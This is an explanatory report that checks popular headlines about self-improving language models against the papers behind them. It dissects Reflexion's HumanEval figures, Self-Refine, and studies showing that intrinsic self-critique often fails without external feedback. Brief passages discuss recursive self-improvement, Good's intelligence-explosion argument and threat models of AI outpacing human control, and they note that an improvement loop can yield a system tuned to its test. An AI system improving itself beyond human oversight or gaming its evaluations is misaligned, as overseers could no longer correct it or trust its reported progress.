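# Headlines About Self-Improving Language Models Compared With the Papers Behind Them

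## What self-improvement means and how to compare a claim with its paper

In research on language models, self-improvement is any procedure that uses a model's own output to improve its later performance. The term covers both a chatbot that rereads its draft and a company whose AI systems help build their successors. A widely shared 2023 New Atlas story about OpenAI's GPT-4 was headlined *GPT-4 becomes 30% more accurate when asked to critique itself*. For the method and programming test behind that figure, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reports a rise from 80.1% to 91.0%, or about 11 percentage points.

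A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. People can steer a trained model by prompting, which means writing the text it has to continue. A prompt can hold instructions, examples or the model's own previous answer. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training the model further. Much confusion about self-improvement comes from readers assuming that a paper describes fine-tuning when it describes prompting.

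### What changes

Surveys published in 2026 classify work in the field mainly by which part of a system changes, though they set the boundaries between categories differently.

The smallest change is to a single answer. The model writes a draft, is prompted to critique it, and writes a second draft. The model itself is unchanged when it takes the next question. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that refined outputs "evaporate when the episode ends". Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that saving the corrected document does not change the model either.

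A stored memory can last longer, because the system saves notes on what went wrong and includes them in a later prompt. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts Reflexion in this group because it feeds its notes into the next attempt without changing the model's weights. Other systems save "skills", which are written procedures with code attached. On SkillsBench, a test that Chen and colleagues describe, skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models brought no measurable gain.

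Changes to the training data and weights have a broader effect because they influence every later answer. The model writes solutions or sample conversations, a filter removes some of them, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest, including any mistakes the filter missed.

A model can also edit its scaffold (many papers say "harness"), which is the set of prompts, tools and code that turns it into an agent able to act over many steps. Memory is strictly speaking part of the scaffold, but adding a note is a much smaller change than rewriting the program that decides when to take notes.

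The broadest change is to the whole research process that produces the next model. AI systems write code, run experiments or tune hardware, usually alongside people, and a later model benefits. Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs by trial and selection, found faster matrix-multiplication routines that Google then used in its own AI infrastructure. Some company claims are also about this process, such as Anthropic's claim that its model Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges.

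Research is spread unevenly across these kinds. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and counted 393 on improvement during use, 340 on training and 139 on automated research. Another 318 covered the evaluator, meaning whatever decides that a new version is better, and the remaining 60 covered theory and safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms shaped these proportions, so the counts give little more than a rough ranking.

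Not everyone would call all of this self-improvement. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require a loop that runs without continuing human correction and in which each round builds on the last, which rules out a one-off revision. The loop may include a teacher model or an automatic checker, so they use "self" to mean roughly "without people".

### Which kinds are recursive

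Self-improvement is recursive when each round also makes the system better at producing the next round. Liu and colleagues write one round as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

Here X is the thing that changes, k is the version number, and Φ is the feedback. I is the improver, the procedure that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. A system can repeat this loop a thousand times and improve X every time without changing I. For the improvement to be recursive, I must get better too. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses the example of a robot learning to grasp. The robot improves if practice gives it a better grip, but the improvement is recursive only if the way it learns from practice also changes.

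By that standard, revising one answer is not recursive, and neither is adding notes under a fixed rule. Training on self-written data is a borderline case. The retrained model writes the next round's data, perhaps better than before, but the recipe people set (how many samples, which filter, when to stop) generally stays the same. Editing the scaffold can count as recursive. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) bases the distinction on whether a change the system keeps also changes how it makes the next improvement. Higher test scores are not enough to establish this, because an agent that has become better at fixing small programs may be no better at redesigning agents.

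Tan, Sun and colleagues surveyed 45 recent systems in *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) and found that the improver, the part of a system that makes the improvements, was almost always a fixed program. They were arguing for their own system, which revises its improver. In 2015, Roman Yampolskiy distinguished "weak" recursive self-improvement, where a system optimises within a fixed framework and meets diminishing returns, from the "strong" kind, where the system's ability to improve itself also improves. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong kind by July 2026.

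The research process is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what counts as the "self". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the whole research operation, human researchers among it. Under that definition, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) can describe weak, non-autonomous loops as "arguably already at play". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is and doubts that doing well on automatically gradable tasks means models can drive their own exponential improvement. Two people can agree on every fact about an AI company and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there, if one takes the "self" to be the company and the other takes it to be the program.

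### Good's argument of 1965

The idea many readers associate with "self-improving" is older than language models. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

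Good's argument started from a machine already better than everyone at everything, and a model that corrects its own Python functions is far from that. The argument also does not establish how large each improvement would be. The total gain would grow without limit if each round brought more than the last, but even an endless series of rounds would add up to only twice the first gain if each brought half as much as the one before.

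*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* says the outcome depends on how strongly better AI speeds up research, how quickly the remaining problems get harder, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into the work. Nobody has settled those quantities, and *From AGI to ASI* says the process may fizzle out for lack of good enough feedback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development, which people, AI agents and automatic tests could carry on together, so it doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code.

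### Reading the numbers

Most claims of improvement rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The programming test in the GPT-4 story is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems released with *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). A solution counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, small programs that run the solution and check the results.

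The score usually quoted is pass@1, the share of problems solved by the one solution a system submits. Pass@k is the share solved by at least one of k attempts. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on each independent try has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%. If a system writes ten drafts, chooses one and submits it, the result still counts as pass@1, although the system used ten times the computing.

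A gain is measured against a baseline, the result without the new method. In the programming results of Shinn and colleagues, the baseline is a single attempt by the unaided model. A stricter baseline lets the old method use as much computing as the new one. For questions with short answers, this is usually self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. It samples many answers to the same question and takes the most common final one, without critique or training. This works because correct answers agree with each other while wrong ones tend to differ, so 12 correct answers out of 40 can still be the most common if the other 28 are spread over many different values.

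*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40. That is a relative gain of 32%, about the size of the one in the GPT-4 headline, from asking the same question 40 times. The model and the test are different, so this does not explain the GPT-4 result, but it shows how much a single-attempt baseline can understate a model's ability.

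The choice of unit also matters. The first row of the table below uses the scores in the New Atlas story, and the other two rows are hypothetical.

| Before | After | Percentage points | Relative gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 88% | 21 | 31% | 64% |
| 10% | 13% | 3 | 30% | 3% |
| 98% | 99% | 1 | 1% | 50% |

The gain in percentage points is the difference between the two scores. The relative gain divides that difference by the starting score, and the share of errors removed divides it by the starting error rate (21 out of 33 in the first row). All three are legitimate, but a relative gain makes progress look large when the starting score is low, and the share of errors removed makes it look large when the starting score is nearly perfect. "30% more accurate" describes both of the first two rows, even though the results are otherwise very different.

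### Five questions for each claim

The same five questions apply to every claim in the sections that follow.

1. What changed: one answer, a memory, the weights, the scaffold or the research process? A gain in revised answers is no evidence that the underlying model got better.

2. Where did the signal of success come from? In intrinsic self-correction the model has only its own judgment. External feedback comes from outside, for instance from a program's test results. Oracle feedback uses the known correct answer, which a user with a real question does not have. Chen and colleagues rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable signal, then running the code, then learned judges, and put the model's own confidence last. They observe that demonstrated gains follow this order, and call it a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Tan and colleagues found that 69% of their 45 systems improved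 against a target that a machine could check.

3. Against which baseline, and at what computing cost? Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 set-ups for spending extra computing on an answer, in which the best gain over plain step-by-step reasoning was 7.1 points, at roughly twenty times the cost. Luck is the other thing to rule out. Suppose twenty versions of an agent are equally good, each with an independent 80% chance on every HumanEval problem. The highest of the twenty scores will come out, on average, near 86%, and a researcher who keeps that version will record six points of progress that never happened. *SEAR* (2026) reports a finding from the same year that lucky draws account for a substantial fraction of apparent self-improvement in language-model agents.

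4. Over how many rounds? One successful round shows that a technique works. A claim of recursion needs several, and evidence that the later ones benefit from the earlier. Gains can also reverse: in one series of training runs on code that Chen and colleagues describe, pass@1 climbed and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, even though the reward came from a genuine check.

5. Did the gain carry over to other tasks? A loop that improves against a test may produce a system that is good at that test. Tan and colleagues compared six pairs of benchmarks, one asking for knowledge of a field and the other for something closer to its practice, and found scores 35 to 83 points lower on the practical side. Five of the six pairs set the best published scores of different systems side by side, so the size of the gap is approximate.

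### The choice of cases

Each case had to be widely circulated and have an identifiable paper or technical report behind it, with published numbers. The cases are therefore examples, not a random sample. Striking claims spread further than dull ones, so the share of exaggerated stories among famous ones cannot be used to estimate the share among all stories about AI. But requiring published numbers may exclude some of the strongest results, along with failures, because AI companies do much of the most advanced work in private and choose what to release.

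## Reflexion and the headline that GPT-4 gains 30% by critiquing itself

New Atlas published "GPT-4 becomes 30% more accurate when asked to critique itself" in early April 2023, about three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The story describes a technique called Reflexion and gives GPT-4's scores with and without it on three tests. On HumanEval, the score rose from 67% to 88%. On AlfWorld, a text game about doing household chores, it rose from about 73% to 97%. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, it rose from 34% to 54%.

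Only the HumanEval scores came from GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, posted on 20 March 2023, Noah Shinn, Beck Labash and Ashwin Gopinath ran AlfWorld on GPT-3, used nothing newer than GPT-3.5 on any task, and reported no HumanEval results. The HumanEval scores of 67% and 88% come from a post on the authors' blog, Nano Thoughts, which New Atlas lists as its source "via AI Explained", a YouTube channel. The paper's results for older models and the blog's results for GPT-4 were later combined and all attributed to GPT-4.

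Other reporters handled the same material differently. Harrison Dupré, in *AI Seems to Do Better on Tasks When Asked to Reflect*, reported that the paper's experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and quoted the authors' description of the HumanEval system as a "slightly-improvised Reflexion-based GPT-4 agent". Farrell, in the magazine Mindplex, repeated the 30% figure for GPT-4 and followed it immediately with the AlfWorld and HotPotQA results.

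The researchers did improvise. *Mastering HumanEval with Reflexion* (2023), the notes published with the code for the 88% run, calls that run a "spin-off" that relaxes the paper's criterion for success. The researchers also reran the experiment once when people asked, and released the logs with a script for checking the solutions.

### How the loop works

Reflexion has three parts. The actor attempts the task, the evaluator judges the attempt, and the reflector writes a note about what went wrong. The actor and reflector are language models with different prompts, while the evaluator can be a model, a program or a hand-written rule. Shinn and colleagues run them in this order:

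1. The actor attempts the task, with any stored notes in its prompt.
2. The evaluator passes or fails the attempt. If it passes, the loop stops.
3. After a failure, the reflector reads the attempt, the verdict and the earlier notes, and writes a new note in ordinary language.
4. The system adds the note to memory, drops the oldest if memory is full, and starts the task again from the beginning.

In symbols, for attempt t:

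τₜ = Actor(task, mem)

rₜ = Evaluator(τₜ)

sₜ = Reflector(τₜ, rₜ, mem)

mem ← the last Ω notes of (mem, sₜ)

Here τ is the record of the attempt, r the verdict, s the note and mem the memory. Ω, the number of notes the memory can hold, is usually between one and three. The method changes no weights. Reflexion calls it "verbal reinforcement learning" because a written note does the job that a weight adjustment does in ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward).

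In one AlfWorld run from the first version of the paper, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, went to desk 2, and tried twice to use a lamp that wasn't there. After failing, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp was on desk 1. It went straight to desk 1 on the second trial and succeeded, while an agent without reflection needed six trials.

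The lamp's location is the useful part of that note. The room resets to the same layout each time, so the note helps on the next trial but not in any other room. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a more ambitious agent that turns several failures into a general rule, such as always checking for empty inputs, and keeps it in long-term memory. The famous results, however, came from retrying the same task. *Code for the approach proposed in Reflexion*, the authors' notes to the original software, describes the method as "a simple retry technique" that can be added to other agents.

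### From 67% to 88%, and from 80.1% to 91.0%

The headline's 30% is the relative gain from 67% to 88%. The absolute gain is 21 percentage points, or about 34 more problems solved.

The 67% was OpenAI's published score for GPT-4, so the comparison was between one team's agent and another team's measurement of the bare model. Any difference in the prompt, the version of GPT-4 or the way the code was extracted from its answer would have been counted as an effect of reflection. In the later version of the paper, published at NeurIPS in 2023, Shinn and colleagues used their own GPT-4 baseline. GPT-4 scored 80.1% without reflection, 13 points above OpenAI's figure, and Reflexion scored 91.0%.

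That is a gain of 10.9 points, or about 18 problems. The relative gain is 14%, less than half the headline figure. Reflexion also removes 55% of the errors, a substantial result on a test with little room left for improvement. The blog's run and the paper's run may have differed in other ways, so the exact share of the original 21-point gain that came from the low baseline is unknown. But if GPT-4 could score about 80% unaided at the time of the blog post, the low baseline accounts for most of that gain.

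Even the 80.1% baseline comes from a single attempt at each problem, whereas Reflexion could write several programs before submitting one, so it had more computing available. Reflexion never sees the tests that decide the score.

### Where the feedback came from

In all three tests, the agent had more information than its own answer, although the phrase "when asked to critique itself" suggests that GPT-4 only reread its answer and changed it.

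On HumanEval, GPT-4 wrote up to six unit tests for each problem, and the system ran GPT-4's program against them in a Python interpreter. GPT-4 could write a bad test, so this feedback was fallible, but it still included facts about the program, such as whether it crashed or returned the wrong number. New Atlas mentioned that GPT-4 designs tests for its answers but left out that a computer executes them.

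On HotPotQA the agent received oracle feedback, meaning that the evaluator compared its answer with the correct one and reported whether they matched exactly. In one example from the first version of the paper, a question asks which role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* was best known for. The agent answers René Artois, the café owner, and is told this is incorrect. On the next trial the agent looks up Sam Kelly, a member of the film's cast, and gets the answer right. It would have had no reason to continue if it hadn't been told its first answer was wrong. Jie Huang and colleagues retested this use of correct answers later in 2023.

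AlfWorld used two outside signals. The game reported when the chore was done, and a hand-written rule flagged an attempt as having gone wrong if the agent was repeating an action and getting the same response, or had taken more than 30 actions. The rule is crude, but it works because loops are easy to detect from outside.

The first version of the paper openly stated these requirements, saying that a Reflexion agent must have a rule for when to stop an attempt and a "binary reward model", which outputs pass or fail. Journalists were not the only readers who missed this. Jang (2023), in *Can LLMs Critique and Iterate on Their Own Outputs?*, written six days after the paper appeared, was drawn to the idea of models correcting themselves "without any sort of grounded feedback", and tried it on GPT-4.

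Jang's results were mixed. GPT-4 wrote a rhyming poem when asked for one that did not rhyme. When Jang asked whether the poem met the assignment, GPT-4 answered that it did not and produced a better one, though a few rhymes remained. On a variant of the river-crossing puzzle and a multiplication of two five-digit numbers, it correctly identified its answer as wrong but then gave another wrong answer. Jang concluded that models judge answers better than they produce them, but noted that a few anecdotes were not a measurement. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, a controlled study by Li, Yang and Ettinger, tested self-reflection without any external feedback. Self-reflection lowered performance on HotPotQA, one of Reflexion's own tests, but helped on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

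### The results that did not make the story

The first version of the paper included a third task, which New Atlas did not mention. WebShop is a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Over 100 requests, the agent's success rate rose from 33% to 35% with Reflexion and from 33% to 34% without it. The experiment ended after four trials because the reflections were not helping. The paper attributes much of the problem to the shop's search engine, whose results limited what any plan could achieve.

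The later version added several programming tests, all with GPT-4. Its results, as Shinn and colleagues report them, are uneven:

| Test | GPT-4, one attempt | With Reflexion | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | +10.9 |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% | +8.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | −3.0 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | +4.5 |
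| LeetCode, hard problems, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% | +7.5 |

MBPP is another set of short programming problems, and Rust is a programming language with a stricter compiler than Python's. LeetCode is a website of practice problems for programmers. A headline writer could correctly describe the relative gain in its row, from 7.5% to 15.0%, as "GPT-4 becomes twice as accurate", although the set had 40 problems and the model went from solving three to solving six.

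The fall on MBPP Python is the most informative result, because GPT-4 started from the same 80.1% there as on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the quality of the tests GPT-4 wrote for itself. Of the MBPP programs that passed those tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong program passes, the loop ends without any reflection. That explains why Reflexion gained little on MBPP, but not why it scored below the single attempt. Unless the drop was due to chance, the loop must also have broken programs that were right the first time, which can happen when a faulty test rejects correct code and the model tries to fix it.

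Whether the technique helps also depends on the model. StarChat-beta, a much smaller open model, solved 26% of the HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion. The Reflexion paper takes this as a sign that useful self-correction appears only in stronger models. It also warns that the method has no formal guarantee of success and can settle on a poor solution, and it lists kinds of program that are hard to test reliably, including functions that depend on outside services, hardware or chance.

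### Tests, reflection and the 50 Rust problems

Shinn and colleagues removed one component of Reflexion at a time to find out which part produced the gains. They ran this ablation with GPT-4 on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

| Version | Own tests run | Written reflection | Share solved | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | no | no | 0.60 | 30 |
| Reflection only | no | yes | 0.52 | 26 |
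| Tests only | yes | no | 0.60 | 30 |
| Full Reflexion | yes | yes | 0.68 | 34 |

The second row comes closest to what the headline describes, a model that critiques its own work without any other feedback. That model solved four fewer problems than one that submitted its first attempt. *Reflexion* explains that without tests the agent could not tell when its program was already correct, so it kept editing through every round and made harmful edits. An agent that could better judge when to stop might have lost less.

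In the third row, the agent saw which tests had failed and revised its program without first writing an explanation, which produced no gain. Reflexion reports that the tests and the compiler caught real errors, but the model's changes did not reflect those errors. Adding the written explanation brought the total to 34.

On these problems, reflection helped GPT-4 turn a failed test into a suitable repair, but it could not replace the test. Both conclusions rest on small numbers. The full method solved four more of the 50 problems than the baseline. Even if it solved every problem the baseline did, chance would produce a split as lopsided as four to nothing one time in eight. Reflection alone solved four fewer than the baseline, and that result is just as uncertain. The eight-problem gap between reflection alone and the full method is firmer evidence that the tests matter.

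### Reflection against simply trying again

The ablation's tests-only agent revised the program it had already written. The ablation did not include a simpler agent that throws away each failed program and writes another until one passes.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) ran Reflexion, two other elaborate coding agents and several simpler alternatives on HumanEval, with five runs for each elaborate agent. One simple alternative called the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests given in the problem. Another, called "warming", did the same while gradually raising the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies. The best of the elaborate agents was not significantly more accurate than warming, and Reflexion cost over 50% more to run. The researchers concluded that whether reflection helps with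 writing code at all "remains open", though they allowed that it might be useful on harder problems than HumanEval's.

This seems to conflict with the ablation, where tests without reflection brought no improvement. The likely explanation is that revising a failed program is different from starting over. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) examines small code models and finds that a model shown its own failed program tends to write nearly the same program again. Written reflection cuts these near-identical repeats by roughly a third. Blind resampling, in which the model starts over without seeing the failed program, avoids the problem. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, reflection scored 6.1 points below blind resampling. At 7 billion, it matched resampling but produced 2.5 times as much text. Reflection may have helped GPT-4 in 2023 partly by offsetting the harm of showing it the failed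 program. However, these models are far smaller than GPT-4, which may not fail in the same ways.

The original experiments on AlfWorld and HotPotQA did include a retrying baseline, which makes those gains harder to dismiss. In the later version of the paper, Shinn and colleagues report that HotPotQA agents without reflection never solved a question on a later trial after failing it on the first. This did not hold when *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments with a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, giving the two conditions the same first attempt. On 100 HotPotQA questions, plain retrying raised the success rate from 36% to 50% over five trials, and Reflexion reached 49%. On AlfWorld, retrying reached 74.6% over six trials and Reflexion reached 76.1%.

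Agents with nearly tied scores often solved different tasks. On AlfWorld, Bai and colleagues found 15 tasks that only the reflecting agent solved and 13 that only the retrying agent solved. A good note helps the agent on its next attempt, but a mistaken one keeps it on the wrong theory for its remaining attempts. When the researchers hid the notes on a random quarter of the reflecting agent's retries, it reached 81.3%, better than either always using the notes or simply retrying.

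They also ran three 2026 models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small tasks in a web browser. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within six attempts.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39 | 55 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50 | 46 |

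Reflexion does better in four of the six settings. The largest difference is 16 points for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop, with a 95% interval from 8 to 25, so it is unlikely to be luck. The 2023 agent made no progress on WebShop, so this gain suggests that the shop's search engine was not the only obstacle. All three models are lightweight and inexpensive.

*DecompGym* (2026) has the strongest evidence for reflection and includes more capable models. Its agents write algorithms that break a large optimisation problem into smaller ones, and a judge explains why it rejects a program. In 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with reflection succeeded 94 times and one fresh attempt succeeded 67 times. Fresh attempts matched what reflection achieved in three tries only when the agent was allowed ten. The reflecting agent also received its previous program, and the experiment does not show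 how much that helped compared with the judge's reasons or the written advice.

Reflection had the largest advantage over fresh attempts when the judge had named a specific defect. When an attempt was rejected for using the wrong method, the next one passed the method check in 42 of 44 cases with reflection, compared with 40 of 101 for fresh attempts. In most of the retries that still failed, the program ran but its solution was not good enough, and the verdict gave less indication of what to change. Most of GPT-6 Luna's failures were of this kind. Within three attempts, it solved 75 of the 81 problems with reflection and 76 without.

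## What self-critique achieves without the right answer

Self-Refine comes closer than Reflexion to what the New Atlas headline described. One model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, and no program or game reports whether the answer was right. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) reported in *Self-Refine* an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. On school mathematics, the only one of the seven where each question has a single right answer, GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

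### What the 20 points measure

Self-Refine gives the same model three prompts in turn, one for each line below:

y₀ = M(x)

fₜ = M(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Here M is the model, x the task, y a draft and f the feedback on it. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt, so the model can use them when it writes the next draft. The loop ends when the feedback contains a signal to stop, or after four rounds. In one example, the model writes a Python function that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then generates feedback that this method is slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 could replace it. The next draft uses the formula.

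These are the GPT-4 results that Madaan and colleagues report:

| Task | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 | +49.2 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 | +32.4 |
| Sentences containing given words | 15.0 | 45.0 | +30.0 |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 | +28.8 |
| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 | +25.6 |
| Faster code | 27.3 | 36.0 | +8.7 |
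| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.9 | 93.1 | +0.2 |

The average mixes different kinds of scores. In the dialogue row, the two scores add up to 100 because a judge compared two replies and picked one. A result of 74.6 to 25.4 is a clear win, but the 49 points are the margin between the scores, and two equally good replies would have scored 50 each. The judge was also GPT-4, so the model was choosing between its own drafts. People did prefer the refined text in a harder comparison, where one refined ChatGPT output competed against four unrefined ones, which makes it unlikely that having more attempts explains the whole effect.

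In mathematics, self-critique failed at the feedback step. ChatGPT said that everything looked good in 94% of cases when commenting on its own solution. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

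### The same method with and without the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens to such gains when nobody supplies the right answer. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer, and answered again. In the oracle version, the researchers compared each answer with the correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched. In the intrinsic version, the model reviewed every answer and decided for itself whether to change it.

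| Model and test | First answer | Oracle feedback | Intrinsic, one round | Intrinsic, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

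The oracle scores could only go up. A correct first answer ended the loop, so the model never had a chance to spoil it.

Without that protection, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell 37.7 points after one round of review on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. On 1,221 questions, the review turned at least 460 of its roughly 925 right answers into wrong ones. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options are usually related to the question, so a model reviewing its answer can easily switch to one that seems better. The prompt encouraged such switches by asking the model to "find problems with your answer". In a GSM8K example, GPT-3.5 correctly calculates that thirty days of yogurt cost $75, but when prompted to find problems, it replies that it made a mistake.

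A less leading prompt might have done better, so the researchers tried one on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, telling the model that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, or to 91.0% with the mildest of three prompts, a loss of one question in 200. The GPT-4 results in the table also come from samples of 200 questions (100 for HotPotQA), so GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 questions. Self-critique made the weaker models' answers much worse, while for the strongest models of 2023 it ranged from useless to mildly harmful, depending on the prompt.

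### Random guessing with the same help

The first version of the paper includes a comparison that shows how much of an oracle gain comes from the answer key. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options. Suppose a program replaces the model's review with a random pick from the options not yet tried, and the answer key still decides when to stop. If x is the share of questions answered correctly so far and k the number of options already tried, the expected score after the next guess is

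x + (1 − x)/(5 − k)

The remaining 1 − x of the questions each have 5 − k untried options, one of which is right. (The text of the paper counts k from 0, but its results follow only if k starts at 1.) For GPT-3.5 the calculation goes:

- First guess: 75.8 + 24.2/4 = 81.9
- Second guess: 81.9 + 18.1/3 = 87.9

Two random guesses halve the errors, whatever the starting score, and four bring any model to 100%. Two rounds of reflection raised GPT-3.5's score by 13.9 points to 89.7%, but guessing would have added 12.1 points. Reflection helped GPT-4 less than guessing would have, raising its score from 82.0% to 85.5% instead of 91.0%. Huang and colleagues point out that someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model.

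### Debate, voting and a better first prompt

A model can also get criticism from copies of itself. In multi-agent debate, several copies answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The original study reported large gains, and Huang and colleagues repeated its experiment with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Accuracy rose from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.2% after one round of debate.

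Debate looked slightly better than a majority vote in the original comparison because the vote used only three answers, which scored 82.5% in the rerun. But three copies that each answer and then revise produce six answers, and a majority vote over six independent answers scored 85.3%. After a second round, the debaters had written nine answers and scored 83.0%, while a vote over nine scored 88.2%. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is a form of self-consistency and that the criticism adds nothing to the vote.

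Huang and colleagues found another weak baseline in Self-Refine. One of its tasks is to write text that uses 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly require every word, but the feedback prompt had the model identify any that were missing. In the original paper, the method raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues told the model at the start to include all the words, it scored 81.8 in a single call. Applying Self-Refine's revision step to those drafts lowered the score to 75.1.

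### Three conditions for success

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined why some studies had reported successful self-correction and others had reported failure. They attributed part of the difference to unfair comparisons. Some studies, for example, asked for harmless text only at the revision stage, or gave a search engine to the reviser but not to the model writing the first answer. Such a system may be useful, but its gain over the first answer does not show that the model can correct its best effort.

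Among the studies they surveyed, which ran to May 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found self-correction working under three conditions:

- The answer is much easier to check than to produce. A list of politicians born in New York is an example, because the model can check each name separately.
- Reliable feedback comes from outside, such as a code interpreter or a search engine.
- Developers have fine-tuned the model to give or use feedback, often on more than 100,000 examples.

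They found no major study in which prompting alone got models to correct their own errors on general tasks in a fair test. The obstacle was the feedback, since models could fix an error once something reliable had identified it. Self-Refine's own count of failures agrees with this. It remained unclear whether self-correction beats other uses of the same amount of computing, because most papers had not compared it with voting or with picking the best of several answers.

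### "Can't self-correct"

Summarizing these results as "language models can't self-correct" is also wrong, because it understates what the models can do, whereas the 30% headline overstates it. Kamoi and colleagues use this summary in a table heading, grouping the negative studies under "LLMs cannot Self-Correct".

Huang and colleagues limited their claim in three ways. First, it covered only reasoning. They accepted that a model can revise its style or make a reply safer, because it can recognise an inappropriate reply better than a faulty argument. Second, it covered only correction without external feedback, which they recommended using wherever it exists. Third, their title ended in "Yet", and they explained that it was "not an outright dismissal" of self-correction. They also warned against both unwarranted optimism and unwarranted fear about AI systems evolving through self-improvement.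 Dropping the "yet" presents a measurement of how a few models from 2023 responded to prompts as a permanent limit, and a threat model that relies on such a limit will understate what later systems can do.

### Training models to check their work

Developers soon began training models to correct their own answers, which prompting had not achieved. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which does this with reinforcement learning. In an update to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues placed SCoRe in a wider trend along with OpenAI's o1. o1 was an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI's training rewarded it for noticing and fixing mistakes in that chain. Such a model does much of its checking before it gives a first answer, so comparing that answer with a revised one misses most of the self-correction.

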